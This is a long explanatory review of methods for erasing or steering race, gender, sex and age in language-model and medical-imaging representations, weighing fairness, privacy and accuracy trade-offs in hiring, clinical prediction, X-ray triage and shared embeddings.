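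A model can make equal decisions while its representation still encodes the attribute. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compares several ways to make Llama-2-7B switch from words for one gender to words for the other. Adding a fixed vector to the representation succeeded 92.6% of the time, but new probes then recovered the original gender with 99.3% accuracy, up from 78.1% before the edit. The study's own method lowered this to 63.3%, but it also reduced a probe's accuracy at predicting the person's profession by 6.7 points. Karvonen and Marks set a value instead of adding one, so their edit may leave less of the attribute recoverable, but a developer who wants privacy would have to test that separately.

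### Newer models and simpler fixes

Some newer models may not need race and gender removed for hiring. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of invented applicants who differed only in name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured applicants with White-sounding names by 2.1 points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap by race or gender.

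This is encouraging, but Gao and colleagues used one fixed prompt. It included the firm, the job and the location, but no description of the company's culture or instruction to be selective. In the earlier study, adding these exposed hidden gaps. A model that passes Gao and colleagues' test could still fail with a real employer's prompt.

Another option is to delete the applicant's name. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models favoured women when they assessed Japanese-style résumés. Telling the models to disregard gender didn't reduce the effect in any of them, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of it. An employer can remove names when using a commercial model, without access to its internals. This won't help when a college, club or writing style reveals the applicant's group, which is where editing the model's representations has its main advantage.

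### Race and gender in clinical language models

In medicine, an accurate model should often show some difference between groups. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, asked the open model OLMo-7B to invent patients with various diseases. About 64% of Americans with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, are women, but women made up 98% of the model's sarcoidosis patients. An edit that made the model ignore gender might bring the share of women to 50%, which would also be wrong.

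To find where the model stores gender, the researchers copied its internal activity for the word "Male" into its processing of a disease's name, one layer at a time. A single middle layer had the strongest effect. Doubling the copied signal at that layer made every sarcoidosis patient a man and left the text about as fluent. The same edit worked with a signal from "prostate cancer" instead of "Male". In sentences about jobs, the "prostate cancer" signal also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 cases.

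The model's representation of race was more spread out. Changing it required editing several neighbouring layers at once, and even then many of the invented patients kept their original race.

Ahsan and colleagues then used these edits to look for bias in more realistic tasks. They took hospital notes on patients with anxiety, removed words indicating gender, and inserted a signal for one group or another. The model judged patients to be at risk of depression 3.5 points more often with the female signal than with the male one, and 8.3 points more often with the Black signal than with the White one. The racial difference varied a lot with the wording of the question. It's also unclear how much of either difference is a fault, since doctors diagnose depression more often in women.

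In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tried to remove race rather than change it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites R as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, so people can often describe what each one responds to. In two Gemma-2 models, the feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use and incarceration. Strengthening this feature made the models far more likely to predict that a patient would become belligerent, and the models' explanations never mentioned race.

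For invented patients, deleting this feature worked better than instructing the models to avoid stereotypes. The table shows the share of patients the models described as Black.

| Condition | Before | With the instruction | With the feature deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

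Ahsan and Wallace count a lower share as better, which is reasonable when the share starts at 99%. But fibroids are more common in Black women, so the lowest share isn't necessarily the most accurate.

The method then failed on realistic tasks. The researchers inserted a patient's race into real hospital notes and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. They also asked whether patients in written cases should get pain medication. Deleting all the race features they could find, seven in one model and nine in the other, changed the model's preference for "yes" over "no" by less than 3%. The racial gap stayed the same in three of the five tests and shrank slightly in two. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race did better, reducing the gap in four tests and overcorrecting in the fifth.

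This is the reverse of the hiring result, where editing worked and instructions didn't. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is entangled with medical concepts in complex clinical text, so deleting a few race features leaves most of race's influence in place. The difference in methods could also explain the results. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer along a direction computed from group averages, while Ahsan and Wallace deleted selected features, mostly in one layer. Trying Karvonen and Marks's method on the clinical tasks would help show which explanation is right.

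Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found independent evidence of entanglement. In three open models, many of the individual units that responded to race also represented places, languages or surnames. When hospital notes hinted at race only through a patient's language or country, the direction for White patients was associated with words such as "Russian" and "Moscow", and the one for Black patients with "Haiti" and "Caribbean". Reversing the strongest units changed some biased predictions, but substantial effects remained. Removing more units could also deprive the model of information that a doctor needs, such as where a patient has lived.

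Clinical models' answers still change with the patient's race and sex. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex to the start of each of 150 medical exam questions. Across six models, 20.3% of the answers changed. This probably overstates the effect of race and sex, because the added sentence also gave an age, which was 45 by default even if the patient was a newborn.

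### Questions where groups should get different answers

Most fairness tests can't detect the harm that removal might do, because a model can get a perfect score by treating all groups alike. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found this in 32 of the 37 tests they reviewed. They wrote eight new sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the model has to treat one group differently to answer correctly. For example, a US clothing shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. In the other half, the model has to treat the groups the same.

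The DiffAware score is the share of correct answers on the questions where groups differ. The CtxtAware score measures whether the model singles out groups only when it should. A model that singles out groups correctly on 600 questions and wrongly on 200 has a CtxtAware score of 600/800, or 0.75. Guessing gives about 0.33 on both scores.

Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores. Telling models to avoid bias lowered their DiffAware scores in nearly every case, even on factual questions. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

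Four of the eight question sets depend on value judgements, such as whether employers should make extra efforts to recruit Black workers into jobs where they are underrepresented. Someone who rejects those values will disagree about which answers are correct. The questions also leave out medical reasons for treating groups differently.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the four value-based sets on ten models, some of them current. They also tried a two-step prompt, in which the model decides whether group membership matters before it answers. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna. Overall accuracy covers both halves of each set.

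| Topic | DiffAware, no extra prompt | After follow-up prompts | With two steps | Overall accuracy, no extra prompt | With two steps | With the first step corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% | 1% | 42% | 57% | 69% | 73% |
| Offensive statements | 27% | 12% | 44% | 60% | 69% | 69% |
| Recruitment efforts | 77% | 25% | 90% | 60% | 52% | 86% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 12% | 56% | 68% | 61% | 82% |

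The follow-up figures are averages across three prompts. Two ask for an unbiased answer and one only repeats the question, so not all of the drop comes from the request to avoid bias.

The two-step prompt raised DiffAware on every topic but lowered overall accuracy on two. On recruitment, the model's first step classified group membership as relevant in 97% of cases, though it was relevant in only half. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct answer to the first step, accuracy rose from 52% to 86%. The model was bad at identifying when group membership mattered, but could mostly answer correctly once given that information.

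### One edit or several

A single permanent edit probably can't serve a general-purpose assistant. A personnel department might need the same assistant to ignore race when screening applicants and to keep track of it when checking which groups the department's past decisions have disadvantaged. Karvonen and Marks want to stop race and gender from influencing particular decisions, not to remove the concepts altogether. Their edit can be limited to those decisions because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

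The evidence against a permanent edit is still indirect. Wang and colleagues changed only the prompts. Zhang and colleagues also switched off neurons in seven of their models, which lowered scores on the recruitment questions, but they chose neurons linked to the principles of equal and different treatment, not to race or gender. A model edited to ignore race or gender might retain enough information to answer questions about groups. Running the difference-awareness questions on the edited hiring models would largely settle whether it does.

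Broader edits seem riskier. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents one for cases where people's attributes weren't recorded. The researchers trained models to predict which answers on question-and-answer websites readers would find helpful, then removed the directions that varied with how the answer writers described themselves. This sometimes narrowed the gaps between groups more than erasing a recorded attribute did, but it could lower accuracy. Self-descriptions mention qualifications and jobs as well as background, so the edit can also remove signs of expertise.

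A company that builds a product for one task, such as screening résumés, can decide in advance that race and gender are irrelevant and leave the edit on. A general assistant would have to make that choice for each request, which is the step that GPT-5.6 Luna got wrong most often on recruitment. Until models improve at this, developers will do better to apply the edit to specific tasks that people have reviewed.

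## Deciding when erasure is the wrong target

Before erasing an attribute, a developer should decide whether the aim is privacy, fairness or robustness (predictions that hold up at a new hospital). Erasure directly addresses only privacy. It may improve fairness or robustness, but a developer can measure those without knowing what the representation encodes.

The reason the attribute A predicts the label Y matters a lot for fairness and robustness, but not for privacy, where a recipient can exploit any link between them. Jones and colleagues match remedies to the route from A to Y and to whether the model should use it.

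| Route | If the model should use it | If it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| One group has the disease more often | Train for accuracy, and consider supplying the attribute as an input | Collect more data, rebalance the groups or remove the attribute |
| The disease looks different in one group | The same | Collect better data |
| Doctors label one group by different criteria | The same | Relabel everyone by one policy |

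Removing the attribute is an option in only one of the six cases. Even a difference in labelling can be legitimate, as when doctors consider age when deciding whether a scan shows osteoporosis or a similar disease. Real datasets can also contain both fair and unfair routes, and Jones and colleagues knew of no image method that handles both.

### Blocking some causal routes and not others

Causal definitions of fairness try to separate the routes. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. If Ŷ is the prediction, a is the person's actual group and a′ is another, this means

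P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X, A = a)

To calculate the right-hand side, a researcher infers the person's background factors from the data, changes A to a′, and recomputes everything that A influences.

Withholding a sensitive attribute from a model can make it less counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that predicts accidents from car colour. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A model that uses only colour therefore overcharges people of that race. In a linear version of the example, a model that also uses race can subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race, so what remains measures aggressiveness.

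The simplest way to guarantee counterfactual fairness is to use only information that A doesn't influence. That is too strict for much of medicine, since sex influences most of the body. Chiappa and Gillam (*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, 2018) instead require only that the prediction stay the same when A changes along unfair causal paths. Their example is graduate admission at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often because they applied more to departments with low admission rates. They treat the effect of sex through department choice as fair and its direct effect on admission as unfair.

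The same approach could apply to heart disease. Suppose that sex affects the recorded diagnosis by two routes:

```
        ┌──► blood vessel damage ──┐
        │    (allowed)             │
 sex ───┤                          ├──► recorded diagnosis
        │                          │
        └──► number of heart tests ┘
             (blocked)
```

In this invented example, women have 2 points less vessel damage than men on average, and doctors give them one fewer test. The model estimates the percentage risk of a recorded diagnosis as 3 × damage + 2 × tests. One woman has a damage score of 4 and has had one test.

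| Routes blocked | Damage score used | Tests used | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 14% |
| Tests only | 4 | 2 | 16% |
| Both | 6 | 2 | 22% |

If men get enough tests to find all the disease, her true risk is 16%. The path-specific correction gives that figure because it adds the missing test and leaves her vessel damage unchanged. Blocking both routes overestimates her risk, because it gives her the risk of a man with a correspondingly higher damage score. Adjusting the men's scores downwards instead would underestimate their risk.

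Some earlier methods averaged over every measurement that an unfair route had affected, which discarded individual differences in those measurements. Chiappa and Gillam subtract only the average effect of sex along the blocked route, so a woman with unusually many tests keeps that difference. For more complicated diagrams, *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes a two-pass calculation. The first pass computes every value with one setting of the attribute. The second switches to the other setting along the chosen routes and reuses the first pass's values everywhere else.

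All of this depends on having the right diagram. If an unrecorded factor, such as symptom severity, affects both testing and diagnosis, simple regressions can't recover the effect of each route. Images add another difficulty because an X-ray doesn't record each cause as a separate variable.

### What it means to change a patient's sex or race

Both definitions require imagining the same person with a different sex or race. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that this misunderstands what these groups are. Causal diagrams assume modularity, meaning that someone could change one causal link without changing the others. For sex, this implies a trait that exists separately from the social differences it causes and would keep its meaning if those differences disappeared. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are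 part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a particular society.

In medical imaging, the problem is also practical. Suppose a researcher edits a man's chest X-ray to look like a woman's. His heart is 15 cm wide and his chest 31 cm, a ratio of 0.48. If the researcher narrows only the chest, to 28 cm, the ratio rises to 0.54, and many doctors would call the heart enlarged. If the researcher also shrinks the heart in proportion, the ratio stays at 0.48. A disease model's prediction for the edited image therefore depends on what the researcher decided to change.

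Researchers who edit a sensitive attribute in an image have to decide what else may change with it. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) generates versions of medical images with a different race by assuming that anatomy is independent of race. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) let makeup change along with sex in edited face photographs, although makeup isn't a sex characteristic, because the checks would otherwise have rejected too many images. Parikh and colleagues point out that changing the sensitive attribute in a medical image could alter anatomy, other illnesses and how the disease looks, so any guarantee of fairness depends on which changes researchers allow.

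Weinberger (2023) replies, in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, that many tests for discrimination change a signal of race rather than anyone's race. In a well-known experiment, researchers sent employers similar résumés with different names, and those with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. This works because employers can infer race from a name but very little about ability. The same approach suits the hiring tests on language models, but it works less well for X-rays, where the features that reveal sex may be the ones a doctor needs. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* objects that even experiments on perceived race assume a theory of what race is and of what treatment would be fair.

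Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, answer the objection about modularity more directly. They compare race to a colour. If a bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one, both the crimson and the red caused the peck. Red is a cause even though nobody can change it without changing the crimson. Race can similarly be a cause at a higher level of description than the features that make it up, such as appearance, names, schooling and social relations. To use this approach, researchers must state which features make up race and which they will hold fixed. This makes their choices explicit, though people can still disagree with them.

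For medical decisions, the most useful reply may be to change something other than the attribute. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, show that researchers can interpret racial differences causally without imagining a change of race. In the heart example, a hospital can ask what would happen if women got as many tests as men. It could try that without anyone having to say what the same woman would have been like as a man. This approach can't help with a route that nobody knows how to change.

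### Testing whether a shortcut causes the unfairness

A developer can also test whether encoding A causes unfair errors before deciding to remove it. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown and colleagues gave networks that predict disease a second output that predicts A. They varied the strength and sign of this output's training signal to make the shared representation encode A more or less strongly. For each test, they trained 125 networks (25 settings with five random starts each) and checked whether stronger encoding went with more unequal error rates.

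| Task and attribute | Correlation between encoding and unfairness |
|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs and age, original data | 0.22 |
| The same, age difference widened | 0.67 |
| The same, ages balanced | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Enlarged heart and race | 0.47 |
| Acne and age | 0.18 (not significant) |

In the original chest X-rays, patients with fluid were on average three years older than those without. Brown and colleagues widened this gap to 11 years by dropping mainly older patients without fluid and younger patients with it. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, error rates varied by about 47% per decade of age after training on the skewed data, compared with 1.6% after training on balanced data. Balancing left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.883 compared with 0.882 on the original data. Weakening the encoding of age on the original data made the networks slightly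 fairer but less accurate, so here it was better to fix the data than to erase the attribute.

Erasing age would probably achieve little in a case like the acne model. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, and the model encoded age and missed more acne in older people. But changing how strongly it encoded age had no clear effect on the gap between older and younger patients. The gap might exist because acne looks different in older patients or because their labels are worse.

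For detecting an enlarged heart, the test supported removing some information about race. Brown and colleagues found that some networks that encoded race less were fairer than the ordinary network and just as accurate. But Kim and colleagues found that subtracting race from frozen models hardly changed the gap between racial groups. Both studies can be right, because Brown and colleagues retrained the whole network and measured error rates instead of AUROC.

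The test detects a shortcut without measuring how much harm it does. It can also mislead if the settings barely change the encoding, or if some groups have too few patients to estimate their error rates reliably.

### Removing demographic information and putting it back

In *FairREAD*, Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024) try to remove shortcuts without losing useful information about the patient's group. They train an image encoder to hide sex, race and age, using an adversary and a penalty on overlap with a second network that predicts these attributes. A small network then uses the patient's recorded attributes to rescale and shift the image representation. The model can therefore learn that a disease is more common in older people, but it has to get the patient's age from the record. Finally, they give each of eight groups its own threshold, set where the true positive and true negative rates are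 closest.

The table gives averages over four conditions in CheXpert. All the methods used separate thresholds for each group, and the gaps are the largest differences between any two groups.

| Method | AUROC | AUROC gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.819 | 0.096 | 0.168 |
| Adversary on the representation | 0.791 | 0.094 | 0.154 |
| Adversary on the final score | 0.820 | 0.086 | 0.173 |
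| FairREAD | 0.839 | 0.076 | 0.129 |

FairREAD did better than the methods that only remove information. But the researchers had enlarged the differences in prevalence between groups, which makes a patient's group unusually informative. They also didn't give the recorded attributes to the ordinary network, which would have made the comparison fairer. Fairness on fractures got worse when they turned off the adversary in the second stage of training, which is some evidence that removal helped.

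The choice of thresholds mattered at least as much. When the researchers set thresholds for the same trained FairREAD model by another common rule, which maximizes the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.129 to 0.176, slightly worse than the ordinary network in the table. A hospital could therefore try different thresholds on its existing model before building a system like this.

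On MIMIC-CXR, which the researchers hadn't used in training, FairREAD's equalized-odds gap for fluid around the lungs was 0.166, compared with 0.304 for ordinary training. For an enlarged heart, the gap was 0.378 instead of 0.471, still large enough that it would be a serious problem in a clinic. The eight groups were also crude, with race recorded only as White or non-White. The researchers had 31 images from Native American patients, too few to evaluate separately.

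### Sex in bone-age estimation

Doctors use hand X-rays to estimate how mature a child's skeleton is, often to investigate early or late puberty. Girls' bones mature earlier than boys', so the standard atlases have separate reference images for each sex. Sex is relevant to the task because of this biological difference, which will exist at any hospital that uses the model.

The developer should supply the child's sex as an input. Suppose a hand matches the average for girls of 11 and boys of 13. If the model can't determine the sex and receives equal numbers of girls and boys, its best estimate is 12. That makes a typical girl of 11 look a year advanced and a typical boy of 13 look a year delayed, and either error could lead to needless tests.

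If the boys and girls in the data have the same distribution of bone ages, correct estimates won't reveal a child's sex. But the model needs to know the sex to make those estimates, so erasing it from the image features too early would make them less accurate. Developers should instead compare the model's errors for boys and girls. Doctors may also want to see the estimate under both the male and female standards for children who have had hormone treatment or have an unusual pattern of puberty.

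### Race in chest X-ray triage

When a model decides which chest X-rays a radiologist reads first, the main concern is that seriously ill patients from one group will wait longer. Racial differences in recorded disease can come from age, access to care, how staff take the image, or wrong labels. Some causes are unknown, and no biological cause is as clear as the one in bone age.

The developer shouldn't supply race as an input without strong evidence that it improves care. Complete erasure is also a poor target because, if it succeeded, the model would prioritize the same share of each group even when one group had more serious illness.

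Developers would do better to check a sample of labels in each group first, then compare missed cases and waiting times among equally ill patients. If they find a gap, they can run a shortcut test. A version of the model that encodes race less is worth using if it is as accurate and narrows the gap at a second hospital. The result for an enlarged heart suggests that such versions can exist.

Separate thresholds are less useful for a queue than for a yes-or-no diagnosis, because a queue depends on the order of the scores. Raising one group's scores moves its patients forward and others back. The hospital should compare every group's actual delays before and after any change, including delays for patients whose race it hasn't recorded.

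### Embeddings shared between hospitals

When a hospital shares embeddings, the purpose of erasure is usually privacy. Linear erasure isn't enough if recipients must not learn a patient's sex, because Askari and Golnari could still recover it almost perfectly with a nonlinear probe. The hospital also can't take the embeddings back if someone later trains a better probe.

If recipients need only one diagnosis, the hospital can send a risk score instead of the embedding. If they need the embedding for one known task, erasure within each diagnosis removes less of what they need, though it is just as vulnerable to nonlinear probes. If they want to study questions not yet chosen, the hospital can't know whether erasure will destroy information they need, so it would do better to control access. Recipients could run their analyses on the hospital's computers and take away only results that staff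 have checked, under an agreement that forbids attempts to infer attributes or identify patients. These controls depend on people obeying and enforcing them, so they suit known research partners much better than a public release.

Erasure can also stop working when the patient population changes, because marginal invariance breaks if the prevalence of illness changes in one group. If men are ill more often than women at a second hospital, embeddings typical of ill patients will come more often from men.

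Privacy and fairness conflict here because a recipient needs to know patients' race and sex to check a new model for unequal errors. The sending hospital could keep those records, run the check on the recipient's predictions and return only the error rates. The check could use a toolkit such as *ShortKit-ML*, which includes several tests for shortcuts in medical embeddings.

### The case for erasure despite a loss of accuracy

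Removing a sensitive attribute may appear to make a model less accurate when it doesn't, because developers usually measure accuracy against the same kind of labels they used for training. Kusner and colleagues give the example of predicting crime from arrest records. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so a model can predict arrests well by learning where the police go. Removing information linked to race would lower the model's score on the arrest records even if it predicted actual crime at least as well as before.

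Correct labels can be objectionable too. If people of one race default on loans more often because employers discriminate against them, a lender that uses perfect predictions of default penalizes them for that discrimination. A lender might reasonably accept some loss of accuracy to avoid this. Shortcuts also do the most harm to people who are unusual for their group, such as men with breast cancer, and good average accuracy can hide the model's errors on them.

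There is also reason to distrust a developer's claim that a route is fair, because developers benefit when they can justify keeping a more accurate model. The claim can't be checked from the data, where fair and unfair routes can look the same. A blog post, *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), similarly notes that path-specific methods assume someone already knows the causal diagram. An outside auditor can't verify that diagram from the model, but can train probes to look for an attribute that the developer has promised to remove. The kidney equation's race multiplier is another reason for caution, because laboratories abandoned it even though it was based on measurements.

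*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends causal methods on the grounds that a diagram at least makes assumptions explicit. Erasure also relies on an assumption, that no route from the sensitive attribute A to the outcome Y is legitimate. That may be reasonable for hiring or policing, where the labels record other people's decisions and a person's race shouldn't affect the outcome. It is much harder to defend for sex and heart disease, especially if a scan or biopsy has confirmed the diagnoses.

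Distrust of the labels also isn't enough on its own to justify erasure, because erasure doesn't correct them and did little against mislabelling in the 660 training runs. A developer who suspects the labels could pay for careful diagnoses of a few hundred patients from each group. That may be too few to train a new model, but it could be enough to compare the erased and original models. If erasure lowers accuracy only on the old labels, the loss probably isn't real. If the erased model also misses more disease in the carefully diagnosed patients, erasure would harm those patients.
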